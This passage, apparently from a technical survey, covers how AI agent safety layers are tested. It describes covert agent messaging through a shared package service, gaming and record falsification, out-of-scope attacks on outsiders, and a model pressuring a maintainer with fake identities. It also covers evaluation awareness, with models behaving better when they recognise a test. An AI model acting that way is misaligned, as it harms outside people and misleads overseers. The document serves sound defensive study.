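The theorem allows a leak through whether a program finishes, but it also limits that leak. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities of what an observer sees for two different secrets, and let $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ be the chances that the program never finishes. Then

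$$\tfrac12\sum_q|\mu(q)-\nu(q)|\ \le\ \frac{d_\mu+d_\nu}{2}$$

where $q$ ranges over the possible observations of a finished run. If the program fails to finish 4% of the time with one secret and 2% with the other, the two sets of probabilities differ by at most 3 percentage points in total.

The paper's agent completed 65–75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL completed 67–71% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 different tasks. The paper's agent also had an advantage, because its plan can mark untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. Without that option, its completion rate fell by 10 to 13 percentage points on the two models tested.

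Two of 1,296 attacks on the new agent succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file that the attacker had replaced. Flow rules can't solve this problem, because the user had asked the agent to follow the file. They could have stopped these attacks only by blocking payment of genuine bills too.

### Labels that spread too far

Information-flow rules combine safely partly because labels can only become stricter, but this also makes the systems less useful over time. Once an agent with memory has read something secret, everything it produces afterwards may carry the secret label, so the policy blocks more and more harmless work.

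Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far labels spread when several agents share a task. They varied which agents could communicate directly and counted the tool calls labeled secret. Fewer calls were labeled secret when agents had more direct connections, because information didn't have to pass through other agents. Across nine arrangements, the correlation between the density of connections and the number of calls labeled secret was −0.96.

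Using more agents also helped, but each connection between agents needs monitoring. Five agents that can all talk to one another have 10 connections, while 20 have 190. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also reduced the loss. No arrangement eliminated the loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that practical systems need a controlled way to lower labels. The simulation used no language models, and it counted labelled calls rather than failed tasks.

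*APPA* (2026) tries to help agents recover when a rule blocks them, instead of abandoning the task. It reports completion rates of 64.2–91% and no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. Even if those attacks were typical, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 0.2%.

*GIF* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much each piece of input affects an output. Limiting that influence would let through more harmless work than banning it entirely, but someone has to choose the limit, much as someone has to choose $\varepsilon$ in differential privacy.

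### Limits on what a filter can detect

The stacking proof shows that filters don't have to add anything dangerous, but not that they remove every danger. There are limits on how much they can remove.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some language models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model, because such a filter can't tell some harmful prompts apart from innocent ones. The proof relies on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that certain problems take a minimum amount of computing time to solve. Roughly, the model runs long enough to work out what the prompt asks for, but the filter doesn't.

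Stacking filters doesn't get around this limit. Ten filters that each use a thousandth of the model's computing time amount to one filter that uses a hundredth of it, and the theorem applies to that filter too.

Related theorems cover any filter that runs in a practical amount of time, but only when the model cooperates with the attacker. Another theorem shows that, under a suitably contrived standard of harm, a model's harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones to a filter that checks answers, even if the filter uses more computing time than the model.

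Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that developers need access to its internal workings. Their theorems prove only that no filtering method works for every possible model, and the proofs rely on models designed to defeat filters. A filter may still work well on a particular model that wasn't designed this way. The researchers acknowledge that their models are contrived, but point out that attacks that once seemed equally artificial later caused real losses in cryptography and finance.

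Designs like CaMeL partly avoid the problem, because they restrict what untrusted text can do without having to detect harmful text. They don't help when the harmful request comes from the user, because they treat the user's instructions as trusted.

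## How to test a layer before and after it is added

Ball and colleagues proved that no fast prompt filter can protect every possible model, but a developer usually has one filter and one model. The developer has to test the system with and without the filter to find out how well the filter and model work together and whether the filter makes anything worse.

### Five steps, starting with the baseline

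Suppose an online shop has a support agent that reads customers' messages and can cancel orders. The shop wants to add a privacy filter that removes personal data from messages before the agent reads them. A test could go as follows:

1. Fix the baseline. The shop records the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools, along with the agent's permissions, and keeps a copy of that system running. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the results will mix the effect of the update with the effect of the filter.
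2. List what the filter adds. The list covers its code and who can publish updates to it, the files and accounts it can reach, the keys it holds, and the signals outsiders can see, such as block messages, delays and missing replies.
3. Measure the risk the filter is supposed to reduce, and other risks too, with and without the filter. Both versions of the agent get the same messages.
4. Test the filter's failure states. The shop stops the filter, slows it until it times out, revokes its key and sends it text it can't process. Each time, it records what the agent does next.
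5. Repeat the measurements with the shop's other layers switched on.

The list in step 2 takes little effort to make, and a developer can stop the test early if the list shows unnecessary access like Trivy's. The list covers authority and attack surface, two of the six properties a developer might want to preserve.

The measurements catch problems that no list would show. For example, the filter might delete order numbers along with phone numbers, leaving the agent to guess which order to cancel. For each risk, at least one test should try to trigger the problem rather than only ask the model about it, because Meng and colleagues found that direct questions can miss a leak.

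### Amulet, a library for testing side effects

Amulet, the software library by Waheed and colleagues, automates much of the third step for machine-learning models. It covers eight risks: manipulated inputs, poisoned training data, theft of the model, discrimination, and four ways of extracting private information. For each risk it aims to provide attacks, defences and measurements in a common format, so a researcher can apply a defence against one risk and then run an attack that exploits another. The researchers surveyed 11 earlier libraries and found none that could test how a defence against one kind of risk affects other kinds.

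One of their experiments shows how much a result can depend on a single setting. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples in the training data so that a classifier gives a chosen label to any text containing a hidden trigger. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to classify film reviews and tested whether differential privacy also stopped this attack. In differential privacy, a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

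| Planted examples, out of 67,349 | Attack success without the defence | With $\varepsilon=8$ | With $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | about 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Differential privacy looks like an excellent defence against backdoors when there are 67 planted examples, but it looks useless when there are 3,367. It limits the influence of any one record, which suppresses a few outliers but not thousands of examples that all push the model the same way.

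Another experiment shows why tests need a baseline without the safety layer. The researchers trained image classifiers to resist manipulated inputs, then made stolen copies by training new models on the classifiers' answers. On CIFAR-10, the copy agreed with the original on 79% of images at a moderate strength of the defence and 87% at the highest. The researchers suggest that the defence may make models easier to steal, but they didn't copy an undefended classifier in this experiment. They did in a separate experiment in the same paper, and that copy agreed with its original 86.5% of the time. Unless the two experiments differed in some important way, the strongest defence left the classifier about as easy to copy as an undefended one, and the weaker versions made copying slightly harder.

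Amulet can't yet combine two defences that both work during training, so it doesn't help with step 5 for those pairs. Most of its tests use small image or table classifiers, although adding the language model took only three new modules.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose the shop sends 200 difficult messages to each version of its agent. Without the filter, the agent takes a harmful action in 20 cases (10%). With the filter, it does so in 28 (14%). A standard test gives $p=0.22$, so the shop could report no significant difference, but a sample this small can easily miss a serious change. The data are compatible with no rise and with a rise of 9 percentage points, which would nearly double the risk.

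A significance test asks whether the results would be surprising if the filter had no effect. The shop needs to know whether it can rule out an unacceptable rise, which is the purpose of a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use these tests to check that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one. The tester chooses a margin $\varepsilon$ in advance, the largest rise they would accept, and the layer passes only if

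$$(\hat p_L-\hat p_B)+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_L(1-\hat p_L)}{n_L}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}}\;<\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat p_B$ and $\hat p_L$ are the measured rates of harm without and with the layer, and $n_B$ and $n_L$ are the numbers of trials. The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the rise in the harm rate. If the true rise is as large as the margin, the layer has about a 5% chance of passing.

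The table shows three invented results with a margin of 3 percentage points.

| Messages per version | Harm without the layer | Harm with the layer | $p$-value | Upper limit on the rise | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 14% | 0.22 | 9.3 points | No |
| 2,000 | 10% | 10.2% | 0.83 | 1.8 points | Yes |
| 20,000 | 10% | 11% | 0.001 | 1.5 points | Yes |

The first result fails, even though it is not significant. The last test was large enough to show that the filter makes things worse, but by less than the shop had decided to accept, so its result passes despite being highly significant.

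The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or they could pick one that the layer meets. A smaller margin requires more messages. If the true risk is 10% with and without the layer, the shop needs about 1,240 messages per version for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 3 points, and about 11,100 with a margin of 1 point. Sending the same messages to both versions can greatly reduce the number needed, because only messages on which the versions differ add to the uncertainty. If they differ on 4% of messages, about 275 are enough for the 3-point margin, provided the analysis compares the answers in pairs.

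Testing several risks further increases the number of messages needed. A harmless layer with an 80% chance of passing each of nine independent tests has only a 13% chance of passing them all. To raise that overall chance to 90%, the shop would need about 3,100 unpaired messages per version for each risk. With fewer, it will reject many harmless layers or, more likely, somebody will relax the margins.

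Published research often lacks such a margin. Waheed and colleagues generally treat changes smaller than 5 percentage points as not significant, because results vary between runs. That is a reasonable allowance for noise, but it doesn't show that a 4-point rise is harmless or rule out a true rise of more than 5 points.

The researchers studied whether training a classifier to resist manipulated inputs helps an attacker guess people's race or sex. Their published standard errors are enough to run the non-inferiority test on the results. On census data, the attacker's accuracy for race rose from 58.6% to 60.6% at the highest strength. The upper limit on that rise is about 3.8 points, which passes a 5-point margin. For sex, the upper limit is about 5.0 points, so the result is borderline. On a set of face photos, accuracy for race rose by 5.6 points at one setting, with an upper limit of almost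 14. The researchers call the effect on census data negligible and draw no firm conclusion about the photos. Both judgments seem fair, but only the census result for race clearly rules out a 5-point rise.

### What a test with no failures can show

A developer might report that a layer failed in none of 300 trials. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

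$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%$$

The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.8%. At that rate, an agent that goes through the layer 1,000 times a day could get past it about eight times. At the same confidence level, zero failures in $n$ trials gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

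When there are some failures, the result is a range. Anthropic's launch test of auto mode had 52 real cases of dangerous actions, and the classifier missed about nine. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions in small samples, gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=9/52$, $n=52$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The break-even increase in dangerous attempts was 5.1 times at the 17% miss rate, but across this interval it could be anywhere from 2.9 to 9.2 times.

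These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. A test with 300 ordinary messages provides little evidence about an attacker who can try thousands of messages and needs only one to work.

### Which combinations to test first

Ten layers form 45 pairs and can be switched on and off in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. Testing each combination with 1,240 messages for each of nine risks would take about 11.4 million messages.

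Engineers who test software with many settings have a shortcut. For ten layers, six configurations are enough to try every pair with both layers on, both off, and each on without the other:

- In the first configuration, all ten layers are off.
- Each layer is on in three of the other five configurations. There are exactly ten ways to choose three out of five, so every layer gets a different choice.

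Each layer is on in three of the five tests, so any two layers must be on together at least once. No two layers are on in the same three tests, so each is also on at least once without the other. The tests can reveal that some pair causes a problem, but finding out which pair takes further tests. They can also miss a problem that occurs only when three particular layers are on together.

The shop should test the full system as customers will use it before any of these. It could then switch off one layer at a time, which takes ten more configurations, because layers sometimes crash and the others have to work without them.

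The next priority is to test layers that affect one another directly. One may process text that another relies on, as when a sanitiser strips safety instructions before a guardrail reads them. Two layers may share credentials or memory, or change the same model's weights. A layer that treats silence as permission should be tested with every layer that could block its messages. Spera's calculation can help find dangerous combinations of permissions. The shop can then test the remaining pairs, starting with those that control the most damaging actions, such as payments.

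### A cybersecurity test that reached Hugging Face

A system tested without a layer lacks that protection, and the test may also give the system access it wouldn't normally have. In July 2026, AI agents in two cybersecurity evaluations acted against real organisations or people outside the test.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, using several models, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but the agents shared a service for installing software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of them discovered that they could use this service to leave messages for one another.

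About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw they had to use could not be exploited. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the required data without solving the tasks. They had read about the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how they got the data, so they didn't simply submit it. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the check, although METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented one. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

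The package service also shows why testing one component isn't enough. An agent alone in its sandbox could only install software, but many agents with the same permission could communicate, divide up work and share what they learned. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

Some of the evidence was unreliable too. The agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified parts. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They warn that these AI readers were often unreliable. The dataset also left out a small part of the activity. The totals are good estimates, but the details of what particular agents did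 are less certain.

### A test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

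In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox.

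Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Five of the models had no such incidents in a combined 44 runs, but even if all five had the same true rate, it could be as high as 6.6%.

A confidence interval understates the uncertainty here because it treats the runs as independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, so the first run may have helped to cause the others.

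AISI identifies several reasons for the behaviour. The challenge was hard, and errors in some prompts made it look impossible without going outside the intended scope. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an agent sometimes acted the same way when it had everything it needed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. AISI had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reconsider quickly enough.

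AISI discovered the incident on 28 July through its general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour started. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of noticing the unusual traffic.

### Official guidance after the incidents

AISI drew three lessons for itself and other evaluators:

- Internet access needs a specific justification and tighter controls.
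- Evaluators should watch a test in real time, with software that can block actions outside its scope.
- The design should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. Evaluators should also check that each task is solvable in the intended way.

In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. By then, according to Anthropic, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

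This guidance is mostly about containing a test. It would have helped in both incidents, since each involved tasks that were or seemed impossible and a connection that the evaluators had not controlled tightly enough. It doesn't cover how much extra risk to accept from a new safety layer or how many trials to run, so the developer still has to decide both.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment good science but agreed it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

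Monitoring would also help with unintended connections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given it access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth only after coming across transcripts that the search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

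Models can also target a protected test environment. AISI reports that every model in one analysis of its cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat, and that one attempt could have succeeded if AISI had not built its infrastructure securely. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that cheating depends on training methods as well as ability.

### Whether these were tests of safety layers

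One can object that neither incident involved a safety layer that expanded what a system could do. To measure how well models could carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI and AISI gave them difficult hacking tasks and removed some protections, so it's not surprising that some did more than usual. AISI also stresses that people can't buy the models in the configurations it tested.

The objection is correct about the purpose of the tests, and these incidents are not evidence that adding a filter makes an agent attack outsiders. But to measure how much a cyber classifier helps, an evaluator has to test the same model with the classifier switched off, a setup very similar to AISI's. The same precautions apply whether the evaluator calls this a capability test or a safety test.

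A safer option is to simulate the whole environment. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), another language model simulated the network and the internet, so the tested model's actions had no effect outside the simulation. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them, as it did in its larger comparison of eight models. Neither set of results therefore shows how many attempts the classifiers would have stopped. Running the same scenarios with the classifiers on would show this without any risk to outsiders.

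### What models say and what they do

After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They took the summary the model had of its earlier work, just before it submitted the malicious code, and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

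With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When they also added a section prohibiting attacks, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%).

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Testing these models only with questions would have made them seem much safer than observing their behavior would. The size of this gap depended partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three showed clear evidence of a gap.

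Mythos 5's reasoning also included many poor arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because they had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that reasoning like this could mislead a monitor that reads a model's explanations. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor probably would not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made it seem justified. Tests of a monitor should therefore include harmful actions with plausible excuses.

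### When a model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and looked at the reasons models gave for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
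| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because an attack looked too difficult. It might do worse if attacks were easier, or if a new layer gave it another tool.

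Anthropic's later models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they would respect its limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the later models' large apparent improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

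A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Let $q$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $a$ its rate of harmful behaviour when it doesn't recognise the test, and $b$ its rate when it does. The measured rate is

$$m=qb+(1-q)a$$

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so $b=0$. Before some safety training, it recognises 10% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of all test runs. Afterwards, it recognises 64% and misbehaves in 4%. The measured rate has fallen by more than half, but $a$, the rate in tests it doesn't recognise, is about 11% both before ($0.10/0.90$) and after ($0.04/0.36$). If the model doesn't mistake real work for a test, the training has made no difference to its behaviour in use.

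Neither a non-inferiority test nor a larger sample can correct for this. A million simulated runs would give a very precise estimate of $m$ but would not reveal $a$. If a safety layer changes how often a model recognises tests, the developer needs to measure $q$ with and without the layer. This is difficult because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognition can also make a model behave worse, since it may attack people it thinks are simulated more readily than real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Its rate of 32% could therefore be higher than it would be in a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still count the attacks as violations, because attacking was outside the task's scope even in the simulation.

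Anthropic has tried to measure test recognition by looking inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, the company found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If the model always behaved perfectly in those 43% of cases, its rate of harmful behaviour in the remaining cases would be about 1.75 times the measured rate. If recognition changed only minor choices, the measured rate would need little correction.

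More realistic tests could reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a setup whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably tell apart from those of real use. Models released since that April study may be better at spotting the difference, so evaluators would have to repeat the check for each new model. Cybersecurity tests are especially hard to disguise because they often take place in simulated networks.

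Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the environment as simulated. Some models also do this during real use, and Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated.
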